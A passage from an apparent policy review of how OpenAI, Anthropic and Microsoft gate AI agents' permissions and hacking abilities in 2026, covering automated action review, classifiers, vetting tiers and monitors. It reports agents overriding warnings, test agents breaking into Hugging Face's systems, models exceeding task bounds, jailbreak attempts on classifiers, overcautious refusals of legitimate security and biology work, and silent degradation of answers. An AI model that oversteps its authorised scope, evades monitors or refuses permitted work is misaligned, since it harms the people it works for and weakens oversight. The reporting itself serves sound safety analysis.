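A refusal also helps only if the main agent accepts it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests, GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, never completed an action that Auto-review had prohibited, whether its time budget was four minutes or a simulated year. But in a separate test where the only obstacle was a warning, it persisted in about 15% to 17% of runs. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of what enforcement adds, but it is a reason not to rely on written warnings alone.

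### A company's policy overrides the user's

An organisation's administrators can set requirements that its users can't override. OpenAI (2026) published some of the requirements it sets for its own staff. They allow only the read-only and project-folder sandbox modes, so an employee can't choose full access. Web searches must use OpenAI's stored index of pages, which reduces exposure to pages an attacker has just altered. Codex can reach a list of expected sites, can't reach the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators can also give different groups different settings.

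The same order of precedence applies to the reviewer. A user can write a policy for Auto-review, and a company can replace the part of the default policy that covers its own circumstances. If the two conflict, the company's version applies. Administrators can also restrict which reviewers are available.

Suppose a bank requires a person to review every request, while a games studio allows Auto-review and names its build server as a trusted destination. An agent at each company asks to upload a file to its company's build server. The bank's request waits for an employee, while Auto-review can approve the studio's in the background. Both companies use the same software, and the difference comes entirely from the permissions each company's administrators set. OpenAI doesn't have to judge whether either company deserves more autonomy, which it would have to do under capability gating.

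OpenAI follows the same principle for the apps people connect to ChatGPT. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that a user's settings for an app don't override the organisation's workspace policies.

### How far Auto-review has spread

By 30 April, about a week after the public release, Auto-review accounted for a majority of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app, and the share was growing. Tokens are the units of text in which AI companies measure usage, and someone who leaves an agent running for hours uses far more of them than someone who approves each step. A minority of staff could therefore account for most of the tokens. For example, if Auto-review users each consumed four times as many tokens as everyone else, just over a fifth of the staff would be enough. The figure shows that Auto-review had become normal for heavy use inside OpenAI. The company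 gave no matching figure for its customers.

Trębacz and colleagues called Auto-review "a safer default" in April, but OpenAI didn't make it the default in Codex. In June, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless someone changed the setting. On 7 August, according to the blog post *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), OpenAI added a command-line option that turns on Auto-review without editing the settings file. In September, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese edition of its guide to these settings, still advised people to start with manual approval for most tasks. Desktop users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before it appeared in the menu, and then had to select it themselves.

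Cost may be one reason. Each review requires extra model calls, which can count towards a customer's usage, whereas Anthropic stopped charging extra for its reviewer before it switched its last groups of customers. The sandbox also makes the change less urgent for OpenAI, since manual approval would have interrupted people on only 7% of actions in the snapshot.

OpenAI did remove some older permission settings over the summer. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on the same blog, reports that a pre-release version in August dropped "--full-auto", an option that ran Codex in the project-folder sandbox with no approval prompts. OpenAI had left the option out of the program's help text, but many people used it in scripts. OpenAI also retired the "untrusted" policy, which made Codex ask before running any command outside a known-safe set.

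At least one other large coding product now offers automated review. On 26 October, GitHub (2026) made a similar option generally available in Copilot, where a model approves clearly safe requests and sends the rest to a person. OpenAI calls Auto-review a compromise and wants agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees, perhaps as soon as late 2026.

### Approvals for always-on agents

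On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working when their user is away. Each dot runs on its own cloud machine with a web browser, and OpenAI's plugins connect it to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). OpenAI began a gradual release to its Pro and Business Premium plans, with a beta for Enterprise customers.

A sandbox around a folder offers less protection with an agent like this, because much of a dot's useful work is sending messages, changing calendars and buying things, which all affect the world outside its computer. OpenAI therefore has to set limits by type of action. When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it uses read-only tools in the connected apps. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relays an example from OpenAI's launch post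 in which a dot noticed that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users adjust what their dots do on their own, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI also wrote a confirmation policy that underlies the user's rules and has higher priority in the agent's instructions than the equivalent policy has in Codex. Early testing found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. Revising the policy fixed these problems in the scenarios OpenAI tested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

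OpenAI also adapted Auto-review to dots and tested it on synthetic cases, 30 for each of six kinds of failure, which now included spending money without sufficient approval and sending messages the user hadn't authorised. Researchers built the cases by making small edits to real sessions, such as deleting the part of a user's message that gave permission. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Anthropic's reviewer had shown the same weakness in March.

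Dots resisted outside attackers well in OpenAI's tests. In 100 simulated runs, they received 50,000 emails, 16,600 of them malicious, and none of the attacks succeeded. They had more trouble keeping track of their own permissions over a long series of tasks. OpenAI tested this with chains of related tasks in which the limits changed from one task to the next, often without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations, but its longest chain had only twelve tasks, and an always-on agent could exceed that in a day.

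## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two sets of permissions

The automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex judge one action at a time. For its most capable models, Anthropic also decides which customers get certain abilities, mainly hacking and advanced biology. It sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which passes many requests on those subjects to an older model. Only customers Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos, which answers more of these requests itself.

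### From 50 partners to general release

This arrangement began with a model that the public couldn't use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies to help them prepare their defences. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets organisations that maintain important software search it for security holes before attackers do.

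Anthropic had selected about 200 partner organisations by June 2026, though published counts differ. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, gives roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 new ones, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the total at about 200. But *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), from the research and advisory firm Forrester, has the partnership growing "to 150", and TechSpot wrote that about 150 organisations had received the preview since April. Both seem to have mistaken the number added for the total. Fewer than 200 organisations were probably using the model on 2 June, because each new partner first had to meet security requirements.

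Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such abilities. Glasswing had reached only about one in a thousand of them, even if the total is as low as 200,000.

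On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and offered Mythos 5 to customers who already had Mythos Preview. The first gate, which barred the public from using any model of this class, had lasted 63 days.

A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had not built the safeguards a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It said the hard part was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but Anthropic admitted at launch that they were not precise. It had accepted that they would block many harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. This explains most of the apparent reversal. Forrester adds a commercial explanation, that a company about to sell shares to the public would never have held back its best model indefinitely.

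### How a request falls back to an older model

Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, alongside Fable to check users' requests and the model's output. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable, and the user received a notice of the switch.

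Suppose a security tester at a hospital group finds a flaw in its appointment software. She asks Claude for a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to break in, so that she can convince her managers to pay for a repair. With an ordinary subscription to Fable 5.2, the November version, the request goes like this:

1. The cybersecurity classifier flags the request, because a criminal could ask for the same code in the same words.
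2. In most Claude apps, Opus 4.8 takes over. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers who connect through the API have to configure this fallback themselves.
3. Opus 4.8 may write something less capable or may refuse, since it has cybersecurity safeguards of its own.

The hospital group must join the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic relaxes its safeguards for security professionals, before Mythos can write the exploit. The group proves its identity, documents its security programme and its testers' qualifications, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An administrator then switches on the access for a workspace or role. If the tester sends her request to Mythos from that workspace, it should go through. The usual safeguards apply if she uses any other workspace, because Anthropic attaches the permission to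 the workspace and not to her.

The safeguards held up well in testing before the launch. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to evade the classifiers. In a bug bounty, people spent over 1,000 hours trying to evade the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

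### What opened and what stayed closed

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government issued an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same.

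The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 85 days after Mythos Preview appeared. Its return is a reasonable endpoint for measuring how long lasting public access took. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, at first only to a set of American organisations. Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations when Anthropic released it on 1 September, so Glasswing's foreign partners had less access to the newest model in September than on launch day in June.

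Meanwhile Anthropic was opening Fable to more kinds of request, one subject at a time:

| Use of a Mythos-class model | When general users got it | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, office work and most other tasks | 9 June (interrupted 12 June to 1 July) | 63 |
| Most everyday health questions and educational biology | 7 August | 122 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | 1 September | 147 |
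| Writing exploits, penetration testing | Vetted customers only | Still closed |
| Professional biology research | Vetted customers only | Still closed |

Anthropic therefore withheld the model for 63 days, but it took longer to release the abilities that had worried it. The public waited more than twice as long to use the model for finding vulnerabilities. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users could not scan compiled programs without the source code.

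Anthropic also shared some of Mythos's results without giving customers direct access to the model. From 21 August, companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't prompt Mythos themselves, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This gate restricts the model's output, and companies can use the product without having their security staff vetted.

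Direct access by application came on 6 October, 182 days after Mythos Preview, when Anthropic added Mythos to the verification programme and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
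| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, with delays from high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The US government helps review applications for the top tier. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI runs a similar but broader verification scheme.

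The programme covers recent versions of Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's cheaper lines, as well as Mythos. This is probably because restricting only Mythos models would soon have done little to limit access to advanced hacking abilities. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on a test of multi-step hacking, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted September model. Opus, an ordinary product line, had overtaken it within about two months. Opus's improvement may also be why hacking requests to Fable still fall back to Opus 4.8, which is several versions old.

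Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic kept the same split and cut the price of both by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Since Fable and Mythos cost the same, vetting rather than price separates the two groups of customers.

### How often ordinary users lost the better model

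At launch, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average and that some of the requests that triggered it were harmless, but didn't say how many. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, calling the settings "deliberately more conservative".

An average across all sessions is a poor measure of how often the most affected users hit the fallback. If 1,000 users had equal numbers of sessions, and the 40 who worked in security or biology hit the fallback every time while nobody else ever did, the overall rate would be 4%. Biologists were in a similar position. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

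The rate didn't fall steadily after June. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. With Fable 5.1 in September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

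Part of the 60% drop comes from a policy change rather than more accurate classifiers, because Anthropic had begun to allow searching for vulnerabilities, which it previously prohibited. Anthropic also measured the drop against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter July version, so the improvement since launch day could be smaller. Neither reduction can be used to update the original overall figure of 5%, because the launch announcement didn't break that figure down by subject.

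Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the gap between their test scores gives another estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Some of the gap may be due to chance, but if the safeguards account for all of it, they reduced the number of tasks completed by about one-twelfth. Benchmarks of this kind may include more security work than a typical programmer does, so the safeguards probably affect most users less.

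### Data retention as a condition of access

Everyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June also had to let Anthropic keep all their prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' clouds. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It wanted to keep the data because some attacks are spread over many requests, each harmless by itself, and staff can't spot the pattern if the records are gone.

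Individual subscribers noticed little, since Anthropic already kept their data for a period. Businesses whose contracts barred Anthropic from storing their data had a harder choice. Forrester pointed out that the new rule overrode those contracts for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. A law firm or hospital with such a contract could therefore be unable to use Fable 5, even if it never asked about hacking. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the policy caused real problems with customers.

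Anthropic relaxed the 30-day retention requirement within 12 weeks. From 1 September, eligible businesses could use Fable with no retention while Anthropic prepared a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That system keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and runs automated monitoring on them there. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. For everyone else, 30-day retention was still the default in November. Members of the verification programme must also accept retention unless their organisation has an exemption, which covers only internal work.

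### Complaints from people refused or left out

Anthropic's case for restricting these models is that attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Proof that a flaw can be exploited helps a system's owner decide what to fix first, but it also helps an attacker break in. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. Giving defenders the model first allows them some time to make repairs.

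Defenders complained that the safeguards got in their way too. The security blog AppSec Santa (2026) described an early case in which its writer asked Claude Code about a worm that was attacking Claude Code, and it refused to discuss the worm. This happened under the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, partly as a trial for a wider release of Mythos-class models. Forrester warned that restricted access and high prices were widening the gap between well-funded security teams and the rest. It also objected that customers depend on safeguards whose scope and sensitivity only Anthropic can set, and predicted that security staff would soon share prompts to get around them.

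Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account, and his business benefits when customers use several models. Still, Anthropic loosened both the safeguards and the retention rule in the release the article covered.

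Anthropic's sharpest dispute with AI researchers was over a limit that users couldn't see. Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's work on building advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips. It made Fable less effective on these tasks, for example by altering the user's prompt, without notifying the user or switching to an older model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that the limit held back those most willing to break its rules against using Claude to build competitors. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that few users would be affected but raised concerns that they included people who help others understand and use AI.

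The researchers had the better argument. Someone who gets a refusal can switch to another model or apply for access, but if the answer is weakened without their knowledge, they may publish a wrong result. Within about a day, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible.

Security leaders' largest protest was an open letter against the government's June order, which nearly 150 of them signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the order set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. His objection is weaker against Anthropic's own restrictions, which at least let defenders apply for access.

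How long those restrictions remain worthwhile depends on Anthropic's competitors. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If they did, attackers could use those models, and Anthropic's restrictions would mostly slow down defenders still waiting for approval.

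## OpenAI's tiers of access to hacking capabilities

OpenAI started a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted security customers abilities withheld from others, in February 2026, before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. Individuals could apply to it, whereas Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. But OpenAI also limited its most permissive models to a short list of customers.

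### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to the older GPT-5.2, much as Anthropic later did with Fable. Security professionals could verify their identity to reduce this rerouting. Willison (2026) describes the check as a photo of a government ID, processed by the company Persona. Anyone who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only tier.

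On 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand trusted access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Willison found the announcement hard to follow, probably because it covered two different offers. Most of the verified individuals would get ordinary models with fewer interruptions, while GPT-5.4-Cyber went to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

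In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the tiers with sample requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web technology, so that a defender could check a repair. The ordinary GPT-5.5 flagged the request or offered something safer, such as a tool that looks for affected versions, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber did so, and GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access.

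Some abilities quickly became available at a lower access tier. In April, OpenAI presented the analysis of compiled programs as a special feature of GPT-5.4-Cyber. Twenty-three days later, it listed the same work among the uses of GPT-5.5 open to any customer approved for trusted access.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, which it had introduced in June for its cybersecurity products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers:

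| Access | What the customer must show | What it unlocked in August |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Nothing about security work | GPT-5.6 Sol, with classifiers that block many security requests |
| Daybreak Blue | Identity, a secure account, legal attestations and authorised defensive work | GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers, for finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and testing repairs |
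| Daybreak Red | The same, with authorised work that includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or simulated attacks | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to do this work and refuse less of it |

From 1 September, every individual in Daybreak also had to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account much harder to steal. Under the rules OpenAI set in May, organisations could instead attest that their staff use a phishing-resistant sign-in method. OpenAI monitors use in both tiers and restricts it to approved purposes.

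The August announcement lists the same checks for Red and Blue customers, although Red customers should face closer scrutiny. The published difference between the two is the kind of work the applicant does.

OpenAI also used the app's defaults to steer Daybreak customers towards Auto-review if they ran Codex with full access. The same customer could therefore get more hacking ability from the model while their agents had less freedom to act without review.

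### How gradual the tiers are

The August announcement includes a test of how often each model responds to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

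Out of 1,000 such requests, a Blue customer would get five more answers than someone with an ordinary account and a Red customer would get 935 more, so the tiers offer almost no intermediate level of access for this kind of work.

The size of the jump follows from how OpenAI built the tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol requests can be stopped by a classifier outside the model or by the model's own training to refuse. Blue removes only the classifiers, so customers still get a refusal when Sol itself would refuse. Red gives access to a different model that is trained to refuse fewer requests.

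But OpenAI designed this test and filled it with the kind of request Red is meant for, so it is very weak evidence about Blue's value. In the May example, the large increase in access came at the first gate for writing an exploit for a published flaw, and at the second for attacking a live site. The tiers are gradual in that each one opens more kinds of work, but within one kind of work, a customer usually goes from almost no access to almost full access on the day of approval.

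The test also counts responses, not successful attacks. OpenAI's other results suggest that Sol had much of the specialist model's skill. With Blue access, Sol did best on ExploitBench, a test of turning a browser flaw into a full exploit, when each model had up to 300 turns. It also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at some other exploit tasks. So the gate between Blue and Red mostly controlled which requests the model would carry out. A jailbreak that overcame Sol's refusals could give a Blue customer part of what Red offers, though OpenAI could still notice this through monitoring.

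The completion rate for Red customers rose more gradually, from 57.3% to 95.0% between two versions of the specialist model, after researchers complained that the earlier version kept refusing legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI achieved this increase by retraining the model, not by rewarding customers for good records.

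### The Hugging Face incident and new release requirements

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on an assigned task. No customer was involved, so vetting customers couldn't have prevented this. OpenAI needed requirements for the model's behaviour and for the environments it ran in.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new requirements.

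According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added further rules when it realised that its next model, Astra, might be much better at hacking. Staff can now use an Astra model only after it passes alignment tests, and at first only in a restricted deployment. Monitors check every run in which the model uses tools, and alert people who can stop it.

OpenAI built a similar monitor for customers. If it detects signs that Astra is doing something unauthorised, it can pause the task and prompt a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action. For developers using the API, the task stops. An incident in OpenAI's test environment therefore led to a new limit on autonomy for customers, including those who never do security work.

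OpenAI says its own testing after the July incident showed that its production safeguards would have prevented it even without these additions. It also built a test that surrounds a hard assignment with easy but forbidden targets. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that on this test GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and its November successor, GPT-6 Cyber, in 0.07%, which fell to zero with safety instructions added. This is a large improvement, but the test was modelled on one known failure. OpenAI cautioned in September, about similar results for Astra, that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

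### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, and delayed the model. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at this level.

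There is good evidence of a large jump in hacking capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5% on 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August, too recently for Astra to have learned them easily in training. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports a smaller but still substantial gap, with Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems and Sol solving 34.

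OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies as members of Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get access within days, but the release was gradual, so general access has no exact date. Notebookcheck reported that the cheaper Plus plan included limited Astra use in Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode, and that buying extra credits didn't bring access any sooner. By 9 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also listed Astra as an option in voice conversations. Administrators of Enterprise accounts had to switch it on for their staff.

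The public got a restricted version that would review code for security problems and write fixes, but refused more advanced tasks such as creating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI also made Astra refuse more requests from accounts it assessed as higher risk. The Daybreak tiers instead loosen restrictions when there is evidence that a customer can be trusted.

Vetted customers also had to wait for full access to Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners got its most advanced cyber abilities, while approved Daybreak customers could use it for common defensive tasks. In May, customers with trusted access could get GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw. With Astra, OpenAI first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and promised to widen access later through Daybreak Blue. On 5 November, nine weeks after launch, it was still extending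 what Riley calls "early Astra access" to more organisations and individual researchers in Daybreak Blue.

The public got a Mythos-class model 63 days after Anthropic's partners did, but got Astra only a few days after its first outside users. This makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because it had already delayed Astra for about a month to build safeguards before anyone outside the company could use it. Anthropic did much of its safeguard work while its partners were using the model. Both companies kept the ability to write exploits restricted long after they made the rest of the model public.

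GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, followed on 5 November. OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the whole tier over the following weeks. Customers with access can use it in Codex or through the API, where requests must come from approved networks by default.

Later in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is also rated Critical, so the Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards, and OpenAI very probably still separates ordinary customers from vetted ones. The Daybreak rules were announced on 5 November, before the model's release, so they don't establish exactly which tasks it refuses for each group.

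EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In August, Sol was the main model available through Blue. Customers who now get GPT-6 Astra through Blue have a far more capable model under the same tier name.

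### When partners resell the gated models

OpenAI also lets other companies build its cyber models into what they sell. In June, about 30 partners had access to an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber and Expands Its Daybreak Security Program* (2026) reports that by August the partners included IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the consultancies PwC and KPMG, and that they could use the models in their own products and client projects.

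A hospital that wants help finding flaws in its network could apply to Daybreak directly, and OpenAI would check the hospital. It could also buy a security product that uses the model. In that case OpenAI has checked the seller, but the seller decides who can buy, and OpenAI might never learn the hospital's name. TestingCatalog describes this kind of access as "governed through partner systems", which leaves the seller mostly responsible for checking customers.

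The partner may be better at this check. A security company that already protects the hospital knows which machines it owns and who can authorise a test. OpenAI can't learn either from a photo ID. But the partner earns money by accepting customers, and a careless partner could give many people access at once. OpenAI recognised part of this problem in April, when it warned that it might limit its permissive models on third-party platforms, where it can see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

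How much this matters depends on what the product lets its customers do. A dishonest buyer gains much less from a product that only returns scan results, as Claude Security does. OpenAI's own Codex Security Cloud, introduced on 29 September, works in roughly the same way, scanning a customer's code with Daybreak Blue models but giving no access to them outside the product. If a partner offers an open chat window or lets consultants run attacks for clients, someone has to verify each buyer and confirm that the owner of each target has consented to testing. OpenAI would need to require those checks by contract and audit them for its own vetting to have much effect.

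### Broad verification or a short list

OpenAI argues that access should be broad because small organisations need protection too and no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers to grant access by objective criteria, such as verified identity, that software can increasingly check. The benefits to defenders are considerable. An early project with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Limiting access to a short list of users leaves most such work to a few large companies.

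The main objection is that an identity check doesn't show what someone will do. If OpenAI verified 5,000 people and one in a thousand was dishonest, five attackers would get access. OpenAI would have their names and could monitor what they did, which should deter some of them. A short list of approved companies also carries this risk, since 200 large companies could together give access to thousands of employees.

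The two companies differ less than this argument suggests. OpenAI verifies people widely for ordinary defensive work, but gives its newest and most permissive models to selected customers first. Anthropic started with a short list but was accepting applications by October. Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, in September. All three companies had gated hacking capabilities in some form within eight months of OpenAI's pilot.

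Neither approach can restrict an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer can't check users' identities, monitor use or withdraw access, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. When OpenAI began its pilot in February, it expected many capable models to be widely available soon, including open-weight ones, and gave this as a reason to give defenders its own models first.

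Gating therefore gives defenders time, and how much depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Suppose an open-weight model matches Astra nine months after Astra's release. If vetting takes two months, an approved defender has seven months to find and repair flaws before attackers can run something equally good. If the lag is three months, the same defender has one month, and organisations left off a short list have none. The case for broad, fast verification is stronger when the lag is short, because slow vetting uses up most of the defenders' advantage. If the lag is long, a leak would give attackers something they couldn't soon get elsewhere, which makes a short list easier to justify.

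Each more capable model also starts a new period in which restrictions can help. OpenAI has responded by restricting its newest specialist model most tightly and loosening restrictions on its predecessor. On 5 November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in the Red tier and began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, released 87 days earlier, to everyone in that tier.

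## Microsoft: agent permissions set by each customer's administrators

Microsoft sells companies the tools to set limits on their own agents, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decide which customers may use their models for hacking. Agent 365 is a console where a company's administrators can see and manage the agents its staff use, including some built with non-Microsoft software. It relies on Entra, Microsoft's system for signing employees in to company software. Entra Agent ID, part of Entra, gives each agent its own identity so that administrators can tell its actions apart from a person's.

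Microsoft introduced Agent 365 at its Ignite conference in November 2025 and put it on general sale on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Entra Agent ID was also generally available by that month, according to *Troubleshooting*, a third-party guide for administrators.

### An identity with an end date

Suppose an engineering firm wants an agent to check employees' expense claims. The agent should compare each claim with its receipts and mark it "checked" or "query", while the accounts staff still make the payments. Following Microsoft's documentation, the firm could set it up like this:

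1. A developer creates a blueprint, a template for making any number of similar agents, and uses it to create the agent's identity.
2. The firm gives the agent an owner, who looks after the technical side, and a sponsor, who answers for what the agent is for and what it can access. Here the developer is the owner and the head of accounts is the sponsor.
3. An administrator puts together an access package, which is a bundle of permissions with rules attached. This one lets the agent read claims and change their status, names the finance director as approver, and expires after 90 days.
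4. The head of accounts requests the package for the agent, and the finance director approves it. An administrator could also assign the package directly, or the agent could request it through software.
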